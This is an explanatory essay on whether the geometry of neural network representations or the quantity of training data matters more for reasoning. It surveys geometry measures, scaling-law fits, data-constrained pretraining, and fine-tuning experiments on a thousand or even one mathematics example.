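# Does the geometry of a neural network's representations matter more for reasoning than the quantity of its training data?

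## What do "geometry", "quantity of data" and "reasoning" mean here?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into lists of numbers and uses them to compute an answer. Each list is a representation of the input. Representation geometry is how the representations of different inputs are arranged, including how far apart they are, which ones point the same way, and how many directions they spread across.

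Researchers often credit the progress of language models, the networks behind chatbots, to larger networks and more training data. But reasoning may depend more on how a network arranges what it has learned, in which case a better arrangement could substitute for a great deal of data. Comparing these explanations requires definitions of "geometry", "quantity of data" and "reasoning" that can be tested in an experiment.

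### From text to vectors

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A language model reads text as tokens, which are pieces of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. It starts with one stored vector (a list of numbers) per token, and each layer replaces these vectors with new ones that reflect more of the preceding text, so "club" ends up with a different vector after "golf" than after "night". The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token.

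Training starts from random parameters. The model predicts the next token of some real text, and a formula called the loss measures how bad the prediction was. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, and an optimizer, usually a variant of gradient descent, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. The model's vectors result from these updates, and nobody chooses them directly. Pretraining repeats these steps over a broad collection of text, now often trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues them on a smaller, narrower dataset.

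A vector of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so it can be described geometrically. In the best-known example, the step from the word vector for "king" to the one for "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so a single direction seems to stand for gender. This pattern is less reliable than the example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

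### Measures of geometry

Distance is the simplest measure. The distance between two groups of points usually matters relative to their spread, since wide groups may overlap even when their centres are far apart. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) divides the distance between two centres by the average radius of the groups. Two groups with radii of 2 and 4, whose centres are 6 units apart, have a separation of 2.

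The angle between two vectors depends only on their directions, not their lengths. Its cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If the directions for two concepts are at right angles, a network can change one without disturbing the other, so researchers have taken right angles as a sign of well-organised concepts. But as Lee and colleagues point out, almost any two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so right angles alone are weak evidence of good organisation.

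A property of the input is linearly decodable if a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector is enough to read it off. To test this, researchers fit a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to the vectors. Lee and colleagues discuss a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes that looked for black and white pieces in its vectors were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes that looked for "my piece" and "your piece" were right 99% of the time, because the model represented the board relative to whose turn it was. Some properties do not lie along a line. Several language models, for example, place the days of the week on a circle. A successful probe can also mislead, because it may have detected something that merely accompanies the property. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, probes that appeared to distinguish kinds of reasoning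 were responding to the format of the task.

Curvature measures how much a sequence of representations bends. As a model reads a text, its vectors at a given layer trace a path x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, with steps vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ. The curvature at a point is the angle between one step and the next, and the curvature of the sequence is the average of these angles. A straight line has zero curvature. A straight path is easy to continue, which matters because a language model's task is to continue a text. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, measured curvature in Google's Gemma 2 on 600 passages. The paths straightened in the middle layers, but much less when the researchers shuffled the tokens. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that straighter paths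 also go with more confident predictions of the next token. But straightness is not a general sign of good reasoning. When the prompt gave a few questions with answers and then a new question, Hosseini and colleagues found that changes in straightness did not track whether the model could solve the task.

Effective dimension counts the directions across which representations vary substantially. A vector may hold thousands of numbers while nearly all the variation between inputs runs along a handful of directions. A standard procedure, principal component analysis, finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. With λ for the variance along each of these directions,

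effective dimension = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²).

If four dimensions have variances (4, 4, 0, 0), the variances sum to 8 and their squares sum to 32, so the effective dimension is 8²/32 = 2. With variances (7, 1, 0, 0), the sum is still 8, but the squares sum to 50, so the effective dimension falls to 8²/50 = 1.28. The representations still vary in two directions, but most of the variance lies in one of them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) explains that this measure, also known as the participation ratio, ranges from 1, when all the variance lies in one direction, to the full number of dimensions, when the variance is even.

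The weakness of this measure is that squaring gives most of the weight to the largest variances. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs it with effective rank, which is more sensitive to the small ones. The small ones can matter a great deal. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) removed the ten strongest directions from the representations of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, and its accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 15.5%. *Style or Content?* (2026) reports that the effective dimension of writing-style classifiers stayed close to 1 while the information about content recoverable from their representations changed. A single number for the "geometry"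 of a network may therefore leave out the part its performance depends on.

### Quantity, quality and diversity

The quantity of training data is the number of examples, or for a language model the number of tokens. This count is clear enough, but it leaves out nearly everything about what the examples contain. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) observe in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* that a trillion tokens would be useless if every one were the word "the".

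Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, distinguishes several properties of data that people conflate. Quality is the correctness of individual samples, diversity is variation across samples, and redundancy is near-duplication among them. A broad sweep of the web, for example, can be more varied than a set of encyclopedia articles but contain more errors. Wu finds no agreed definition of data quality, and some researchers count diversity as part of it. Someone who claims that "better data" improved a model may mean any of these properties.

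We can sometimes calculate how much extra data would make up for lower quality. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) uses an effective sample size, the number of clean examples that would be as useful as the noisy ones. If a network learns from D yes-or-no labels and a share η of them has been flipped at random, the effective sample size is D × (1 − 2η)². With one label in ten wrong, 1,000 examples are as useful as 640 clean ones. With one in four wrong, they are as useful as 250. The effective sample size falls to zero as the share of wrong labels approaches one half, where no amount of extra data helps.

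Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) tested the effect of diversity directly in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*. They trained small Transformers (the architecture behind most current language models) to translate English sentences into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases such as "on the plate" only described the object, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". In the test sentences, such phrases described the subject, as in "The pizza in the oven burned", and accuracy was 2.1%. Adding 60% more training sentences, with new words in the old structures, left accuracy about the same, at 1.7%. Adding new kinds of noun phrase, along with plurals and verb tenses, raised it to 73.3%, and two further artificial structures raised it to 92.4%. The total amount of text was about the same as in the set with 60% more sentences, and none of the additions was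 the structure being tested.

So if doubling the data improves performance, the cause may be greater variety, which usually comes with quantity. But variety does not always decide the result. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on 50 worked solutions was about as effective with 10 problems and 5 solutions each as with 50 problems and one solution each. The quality of the solutions mattered more. This may be because the model's pretraining data was already varied, unlike that of the small Transformers.

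### What counts as reasoning

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what reasoning is. For this question, we can define it by what the experiments test, and most of them test one of three abilities.

The first is inferring a relation that the network has never seen. Hosseini and colleagues test this with a hidden 4 × 4 grid. Each of the 16 locations has four words with similar meanings, and the model reads a long walk around the grid in which a word stands in for each location. The researchers leave out every step between certain pairs of words, then test the model on those pairs. To succeed, the model must work out from the other words that the two locations are neighbours.

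Another is compositional generalization, which means handling new combinations of parts that the network saw separately in training. Examples include the test with the pizza in the oven and SCAN, an artificial dataset in which a network turns commands into sequences of actions. During training, the network may see "jump" only on its own, but see "look opposite left" and "run opposite right" in full. It then has to produce the actions for "jump opposite right", which are to turn right twice and jump.

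The ability closest to the everyday sense of "reasoning" is solving problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, in several steps where later steps use the results of earlier ones. Models often write out these steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers usually score models by the final answer, or by whether a program passes its tests.

A correct answer doesn't prove reasoning in any of these cases, because the training data may have contained the answer or something very similar. The grid and the artificial languages are designed to guard against this, since the researchers know exactly what the network was trained on. Mathematics and programming problems are closer to what people want models to do, but when a model has been pretrained on trillions of tokens, it is much harder to know which problems are new to it. The two kinds of test may give different results,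 which should be trusted for different reasons.

### Why the comparison needs care

The geometry of a network's representations results from the training data, the architecture (how the units connect), the objective (the loss that training minimizes) and the optimizer. Changing any of these can change the geometry, so an engineer cannot set it independently of the data.

Training data affects representations in *Facts in Stats* (2025), where networks that learned from data of low diversity ended up with poor features in their last layer, and retraining only the output stage on more varied data did not fix them. The training procedure matters too. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compare networks that draw the same picture but were trained in different ways, and their internal representations look radically different. In language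 models, Li and colleagues trace changes in geometry to three conditions acting together: the objective of predicting the next token, the very uneven frequencies of words, and vectors with far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has entries. In later stages of training, fine-tuning on worked examples or human preferences spread the representations across more directions, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers concentrated them in fewer.

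Adding data may therefore improve reasoning by changing the geometry, in which case the two are not competing explanations. Researchers can compare them more cleanly by holding the data fixed and varying the architecture, objective or optimizer, or by holding those fixed and varying the quantity of data. This is still imperfect, because a new architecture changes more than the geometry.

Intervening on the representations themselves seems more direct, but it also has problems. In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) injected noise into image classifiers and found that accuracy fell as the geometry degraded, with a correlation of −0.94. Yadav takes this as evidence of causation, but noise also destroys information, so accuracy would have fallen on almost any theory. Yadav also tried to improve the geometry by discarding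 the weakest directions while keeping 95% of the variance. Accuracy barely changed (a loss of 0.03 percentage points on average), so this test did not show that better geometry improves accuracy.

### Three senses of "matters more"

"Matter more" can be a statistical claim that one factor explains more of the difference between existing models. Liu and colleagues compared 92 open language models and found that adding details of architecture and data composition to size and token count improved predictions of performance by 3–28%. This means scale is not the only factor, but the added details were not measures of geometry, so the result is little evidence for geometry in particular. Yadav measured geometry in 52 image classifiers. After he controlled for network size, the effective dimension of the last layer correlated with accuracy at 0.75 on one set of images and 0.67 on another. Those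 classifiers had all learned from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so the quantity of data could explain little of the difference between them. Classifying photographs is also quite different from reasoning. Results of this sort depend heavily on which models are in the sample and how much each factor varies among them.

It can also mean that a change saves more data. The natural unit for this is the data multiplier, which is how many times more data a baseline needs to match the changed method. If the usual method needs 10 billion tokens to reach some score and a new objective needs 2 billion, the multiplier is 5. This is a claim about sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level. For anyone short of data, it is the most useful sense in practice. A multiplier measured at one score or model size may not hold at another.

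In the strongest sense, one factor matters more than the other if it sets a limit that the other cannot lift. If a network arranges its representations in a way that rules out some inference, no number of additional examples of the same kind will help. Likewise, no arrangement can supply a fact that is neither in the data nor implied by it. The experiment by Moisio and colleagues appears to show such a limit, since accuracy stayed near 2% after 60% more of the same data was added. But 60% is a small increase by the standards of the field, and the result doesn't show what a hundredfold increase would do. Claims about limits need either a proof or tests across a very wide range of data sizes.

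Something can matter in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a change in architecture might cut the data needed by nine tenths but explain little of the difference between today's leading models, because all of them have already adopted it.

Three views recur in the literature. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster and essayist Dwarkesh Patel argues that "data is the real driver of progress" and doubts that models have become much better at learning from less of it. Kumar and colleagues worry that good performance can hide poor representations, and that adding data and computation may not fix them. The third view is that geometry is the means by which data and training improve reasoning, so asking which matters more is a little like asking whether a student's progress came from the lessons or from what the student understood. The findings of Li and colleagues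 fit this view best. During pretraining, the loss fell steadily while the geometry went through distinct phases, and different abilities improved in different phases.

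## How far does more data alone improve reasoning?

The case for data rests mainly on scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's loss falls as its parameters, data or computation grow. Researchers train many small models, fit the formula to their losses, and use it to predict the losses of larger ones. They can also use it to calculate how much a larger dataset should lower the loss, and how far a larger model could make up for a smaller dataset. It is less clear whether a lower loss improves reasoning.

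### The law and its constants

The most widely used scaling law is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to their results. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β set how fast these two terms shrink, and some theories trace them to the dimension of the training data.

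Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of data, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that most of any extra budget should go into size. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models and found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with as much computation as an earlier model, Gopher, but with 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and over four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than 7 points above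 Gopher.

Researchers still disagree about why the 2020 result was inaccurate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to extrapolation from the early part of training runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite work that attributes it to how parameters were counted and to poor tuning of settings such as the learning rate. In their own experiments on small models, tuning mattered most. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each scale, but obtained an accurate one when they tried 256. So the constants in a scaling law depend on how well the researchers trained their models, as well as on the data.

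The 2022 constants also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours in a published graph, refitted the law, and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The original constants implied that about 70 tokens per parameter was best, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Chinchilla itself used.

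| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

### What doubling the data does

Doubling D multiplies the data term by 2^(−β), which reduces it by 18% with the original constants and by 22% with the corrected ones. Halving the term takes about 11 times as much data with the original constants, or nearly 7 times as much with the corrected ones.

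The effect on the total loss is much smaller. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the corrected law gives

1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 = 1.974.

Another 1.4 trillion tokens would lower the part of the loss caused by limited data from 0.075 to 0.058, reducing the total loss by less than 1%. Even unlimited data would reduce the loss by only 0.075, because the model's size would still limit its performance.

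But small differences in loss can matter a lot. Gopher's loss, calculated with the same constants, is only about 0.03 higher than Chinchilla's, yet the two models were more than 7 points apart on MMLU. Developers have also trained small models on more data because they are cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter, which is far more than the ratio that minimizes loss for a given training budget.

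### How much data could a larger model save?

If a larger model needs less data to reach the same loss, we can use the law to calculate, in three steps, how much data a model of unlimited size would need.

Start with a model that makes the best use of its training budget. If we make it 1% larger, we have to give it about 1% less data. The size term then falls by α% of itself, and the data term rises by β% of itself. At the best split these changes cancel, so

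α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

Now let the number of parameters grow without limit, so that the size term vanishes. To keep the loss the same, the data term alone can be as large as both terms were before. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that achieves this, then

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.

Solving for the saving gives

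D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

Unlimited model size would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 8.5 with the exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues, and about 7 with the corrected ones. Such a model could match Chinchilla with roughly 200 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Patel makes a similar calculation in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, gets a factor of about ten, and concludes that size alone cannot explain why people learn from so much less data. If the law is right, any method that saves more data than this has to change the law's constants. For example, a new architecture that halved B would improve the loss as much as training on nearly 7 times the data. A better geometry could affect a scaling law in this way, among others.

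The calculation assumes that the law holds for infinitely large models, far outside the range in which anyone has tested it. The largest models in the fit had about 16 billion parameters. The law already fitted badly for the five runs with the least data for their size, so Besiroglu and colleagues left them out. Some of these runs had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar budgets.

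Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that the law's errors grow wherever size and data are badly out of balance. The law simply adds the two terms, so it treats the benefit of more data as the same for a small model as for a large one. In their measurements, increasing both together helped more than the sum would suggest. They therefore raised the sum of the two terms to a power k:

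L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

The power k cancels out of the derivation above, so the formula for the saving stays the same, but the fitted exponents change. On one large set of training runs, the saving from unlimited parameters drops from about 14-fold under the simple law to about 8-fold under the new one. On another, it drops from about 8-fold to under 3-fold. A larger model can probably replace some data, but the figure of 7 or 8.5 is a rough estimate for one family of models and may be too high.

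### Does a lower loss mean better reasoning?

The loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and most of them take little reasoning to predict. A model could lower its loss by learning more names and idioms without getting better at mathematics.

Some evidence suggests that loss is still a good guide to ability. Lourie and colleagues rely on a 2025 finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities, provided they learned from the same data, even if they differ in size or architecture. If this holds generally, a better geometry can improve reasoning only by lowering the loss, so we could judge any proposed geometry by the loss alone. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also finds that models trained in several different ways fall on a single curve relating loss to ability. But its models were too small to solve the mathematics and programming problems,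 so the researchers measured how well the models predicted the text of the correct answers, which is closer to measuring loss than reasoning.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models with the same design, size and amount of data that differed only in weight decay, a setting that shrinks the parameters slightly at every update. After fine-tuning, the models with lower pretraining loss usually reasoned better, but in three of the five groups, some reasoned worse than models with higher loss. A training method can therefore improve later reasoning without lowering the pretraining loss. Something other than the loss must explain this, and the model's geometry is a plausible candidate, although the comparison does not establish that.

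Loss also predicts ability less reliably on single tasks than on averages across tasks. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier result that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably with scale. Reasoning also depends more than knowledge does on training after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares models that have only been pretrained with the best results developers have achieved by training similar models further. The pretrained-only models scored close to the best results on a knowledge-heavy test, but far below them on hard mathematics problems.

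In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that pretraining data matters substantially for reasoning. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human chess games, which let them control exactly what the models had seen. They then fine-tuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and trained them further on chess puzzles by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct solutions. The pretraining loss predicted how well the models solved puzzles at the end, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during reinforcement learning, and the number of tokens affected the rate of improvement more than the number of parameters did.

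The same pattern appeared in a language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained mostly on mathematical text. Versions pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens scored higher than versions pretrained on as few as 10 billion, and gained more from the same amount of reinforcement learning. All the versions came from a single training run, so those with more data also had more computation, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Still, it is good evidence that more pretraining helps reasoning, partly by making later training more productive.

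### Separate laws for separate skills

If reasoning and knowledge respond differently to data, a single scaling law for average loss will hide the difference. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) looked for the best balance of model size and training data for each skill separately. They trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets and tested them on 19 sets of questions. For the same compute budget, the best model for factual questions was larger and trained on less data than the best model for programming.

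One possible reason that factual recall needed more parameters than programming was that the training data contained more factual text than code. To test this, the researchers raised the share of code from about a tenth to over four fifths. The best model for programming became larger as the share of code rose, but at equal shares factual recall still needed more parameters. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress. A program follows rules that a model can reuse, whereas learning one poet's birthplace doesn't help a model predict another's.

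If programming stands in for reasoning, this favours data over size, but not data over geometry, because all the models had similar architectures and nobody measured their representations. Roberts and colleagues chose programming because reasoning is hard to define, and they accept that other kinds of reasoning may behave differently. They measured how well the models predicted the correct code, not whether the programs the models wrote ran, and they varied the proportions only at the smallest budget.

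In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) studied inference more directly. They trained the model on simple facts linking two things, such as "A is B's father" and "B is C's father". The model then had to deduce facts it had never seen, such as that A is C's grandfather, by choosing from ten options without writing out any steps. In the main experiments, random numbers replaced all the names so that the wording could not hint at the answer.

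Once a model was large enough and trained for long enough, its best achievable score depended on the data, not on the model's size. Larger models could match that score but did not beat it, and they could get worse if trained for too long. The smallest model able to reach it grew in proportion to the complexity of the web of facts, by about 124 parameters for each extra bit of information, or 0.008 bits per parameter. Other researchers have estimated that models can memorize about 2 bits per parameter, but the two studies measure information so differently that the gap is hard to interpret.

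The ceiling depended on the data, but not only on its amount. More facts improved the score, and so did a greater variety of relations among the same number of facts and a larger share of facts that illustrated the rules. All the models were Transformers, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether the same law would hold for another architecture. We would need to know that to compare data with geometry.

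Improving reasoning through data alone can also require very large amounts of it. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small models to answer questions that chain together two, three or four facts, again without writing out the steps. The models succeeded, but the data they needed grew exponentially with the number of facts in the chain. Presenting the easier questions first reduced the data requirement but did not eliminate it. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) notes that models do not have the same trouble combining facts when the prompt contains them. The obstacle may therefore be how a model stores and retrieves what it has learned, in which case adding data would compensate for the problem without fixing it.

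### What can replace fresh data?

Developers may not be able to keep adding data. The supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining grows about fourfold. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues therefore asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of data and unlimited computation. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, a tiny amount by current standards, and tried to get the loss as low as possible.

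The obvious approach is to train on the same text several times. In earlier scaling laws, each pass counts for a fixed fraction δ of the one before, so unlimited passes over n tokens are equivalent to n/(1 − δ) fresh tokens. With δ = 0.75, that is four times the original data. In practice the first few passes are nearly as good as new text, but later ones can do harm. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the loss eventually rises, and Kim and colleagues saw the same. Their model with 300 million parameters did best with 8 passes. With more, it overfitted, meaning it learned accidental details of the training text that do not carry over to new text.

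Larger models did not solve the problem. Under the standard method, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. This contradicts the simple scaling law, in which extra parameters always help. It happened in exactly the situation that the calculation for unlimited parameters covers.

Regularization, meaning methods that discourage overfitting, did help. Kim and colleagues used one such method, weight decay, and found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, larger models again did better than smaller ones. Their model with 1.4 billion parameters did as well as the standard method would with 2.09 times the data, and they estimate that a model of unlimited size would reach 2.29 times. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also finds that strong weight decay reduces the harm from repetition by about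 70%, although it makes the model slightly worse when each text appears only once.

The largest gains came from ensembles. An ensemble averages the predictions of several models trained separately on the same data from different random starting points. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models had a data multiplier of 3.75. Kim and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would have a multiplier of 5.17.

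An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run, but a single model can get most of the benefit through distillation, in which a new model is trained on text that the old ones generate. Kim and colleagues distilled eight models into one of 300 million parameters and kept 83% of the improvement. More surprisingly, when they trained a new model on a mixture of the original text and the output of a single model of the same size, it clearly outperformed that earlier model, although the process added no new information about the world.

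So the same data can be worth several times more under a better training method. The multipliers of 2.09 and 3.75 come from models that Kim and colleagues actually trained, and are more reliable than the extrapolated ones. They tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and found little sign of the advantage shrinking, but leading models learn from thousands of times more. They did not measure geometry, so the gains are evidence for training methods in general rather than for geometry in particular. Their explanation of why ensembles work comes closest to geometry. Data often contains several features that would each be enough to get most answers right. A single network tends to learn only one of them, while separate networks learn different ones. If that is correct, a network that represented all of these features might make the ensemble unnecessary.

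It is less clear how much of this carries over to reasoning. The best ensemble beat the best standard model by 9% on average, but on fairly easy questions about science and everyday physics. The most relevant result is from mathematics. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports a data multiplier of 17.5 when an existing model was trained further on mathematical text. Hashimoto, in his lecture *Back to the future*, credits this result to ensembles and to better settings, such as the number of passes. The saving is much larger than the others, but the model had already learned a great deal from other text.

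Hashimoto also describes a way to produce new text from existing text. The researchers find pairs of similar documents, train a model to write one from the other, and use it to generate more documents. For a 3-billion-parameter model, adding this synthetic text gave about half the improvement that the same amount of fresh text would have given.

Repetition is even more useful when the data consists of worked solutions. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares many passes over a small set of long chains of thought with a single pass over a larger set, using the same number of training updates. The model trained repeatedly on the smaller set reasoned better.

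## Can about a thousand examples be enough to teach a network to reason?

In 2025, two research groups each fine-tuned a language model on about a thousand worked solutions, and each model then solved at least half the problems in a difficult mathematics competition. In the same year, small networks with no pretraining learned from about a thousand puzzles and outscored several leading language models on a reasoning test. In both cases, the networks learned from much more than those thousand examples, so the results don't by themselves show that reasoning needs little data.

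### Fine-tuning on a thousand solutions

For *LIMO* (2025), Ye, Huang and colleagues started with tens of millions of mathematics problems and kept 817. They discarded problems that existing models could solve easily, balanced the topics, and chose solutions that gave the most space to the difficult steps and included frequent checks of the results. Other AI models had written many of these solutions. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,029 questions, had one of Google's Gemini models write the solutions, and selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety.

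Both groups fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They tested it on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong American high-school students, and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Study | Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| | NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% |
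| | OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| | LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 94.8% |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | None | 0 | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| | Selected solutions | 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% |
| | All solutions | 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% |

The two groups got different AIME scores for the same original model, partly because they ran the test differently. The exam has only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points, and small differences in score mean little.

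The larger datasets compared with LIMO had solutions from other sources, so that comparison mixes quantity with quality. The comparison in *s1* is fairer, because its 1,000 solutions come from the full set of 59,000, all written by the same Gemini model. Training on the full set produced no clear gain, although the margin of error on AIME runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. Selection mattered more, since 1,000 solutions chosen at random from the same pool gave only 36.7% on AIME. But the researchers needed the large pool to select from.

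More data may still help if it is good enough. Muennighoff and colleagues also list a score of 72.6% on AIME for a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 solutions. Those solutions came from DeepSeek's R1, a stronger model than the Gemini model, so quantity may not explain the whole gap. It is still unclear whether training on 1,000 solutions could achieve the same score.

Only 53.6% of the 1,000 training solutions in *s1* reached the right answer. The model probably learned less from the answers than from the working in the solutions, such as writing at length and checking each step. The effect of longer reasoning supports this. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the researchers replaced the end-of-reasoning marker with the word "Wait", so it continued. This raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7% with no extra training.

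### What pretraining had already supplied

Both groups credit pretraining for their results. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model was already exposed to a great deal of reasoning in the trillions of tokens it was pretrained on, and that fine-tuning only activated the ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives the same explanation. The fine-tuning sets are tiny by comparison. The 817 LIMO solutions would total about 13 million tokens even if each one filled the 16,384-token limit.

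Ye and colleagues tested the explanation by fine-tuning an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 solutions. It has the same architecture and number of parameters as the newer model, but its pretraining data was worse, especially in mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME and about 60% on MATH500, while the newer model scored 57.1% and 94.8%. Since the architecture and fine-tuning data were the same, pretraining made most of the difference. This shows that 817 examples are enough only for a model that has already learned a lot, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the quantity of pretraining data, because the quality changed too. Similarly, in chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with more pretraining gained more from later training.

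### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the training set to one problem and its answer. The model writes many solutions, a program rewards the ones with the right final answer, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to make those solutions more likely. The researchers started with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialized in mathematics. Training on one geometry problem raised its MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score it reached after training on 1,209 problems that included this one.

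Another problem, about the pressure of wind on a sail, worked about as well. Its last step is to find the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The untrained model already gave that answer in 57.8% of its attempts, while the dataset's answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong. The model therefore seems unlikely to have learned any new mathematics from this problem.

The number of examples also understates the amount of training. The model made 1,024 attempts at the problem in every step, so after 1,400 steps it had learned from over 1.4 million of its own attempts. Within 100 steps it was solving the training problem almost every time, but its accuracy on other problems kept rising long afterwards.

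Much of the gain did not depend on an informative reward. When Wang and colleagues replaced the answer to the sail problem with a number the model would never guess, the model's MATH500 score still rose to 64.4%. When they removed the reward and trained the model only to make its outputs more varied, the score rose to 63.4%, a gain about 70% as large as the full method produced on the same problem. Better formatting explains part of this, because the untrained model sometimes gave no final answer that a program could score. The researchers attribute a large part of the gain to better formatting, whether they trained on one problem or on 1,209, but training on the sail problem also produced a clear gain beyond that.

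The results were weaker for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Training on the sail problem raised its score from 40.8% to 45.8%, and training on all 1,209 problems raised it to 43.2%. Since the full set did no better, the limit seems to be the model's existing ability or the method, rather than the number of problems.

*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one specially designed problem improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology as well as mathematics. It suggests that the structure of an example matters more than the number of examples. That may be right, but if a model can gain 27 points with no reward, a large gain from one example is weak evidence that the model learned to reason from it.

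### Leaked tests

Random rewards can also raise scores. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. They did little for Llama and OLMo2 models, or made them worse, and most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025.

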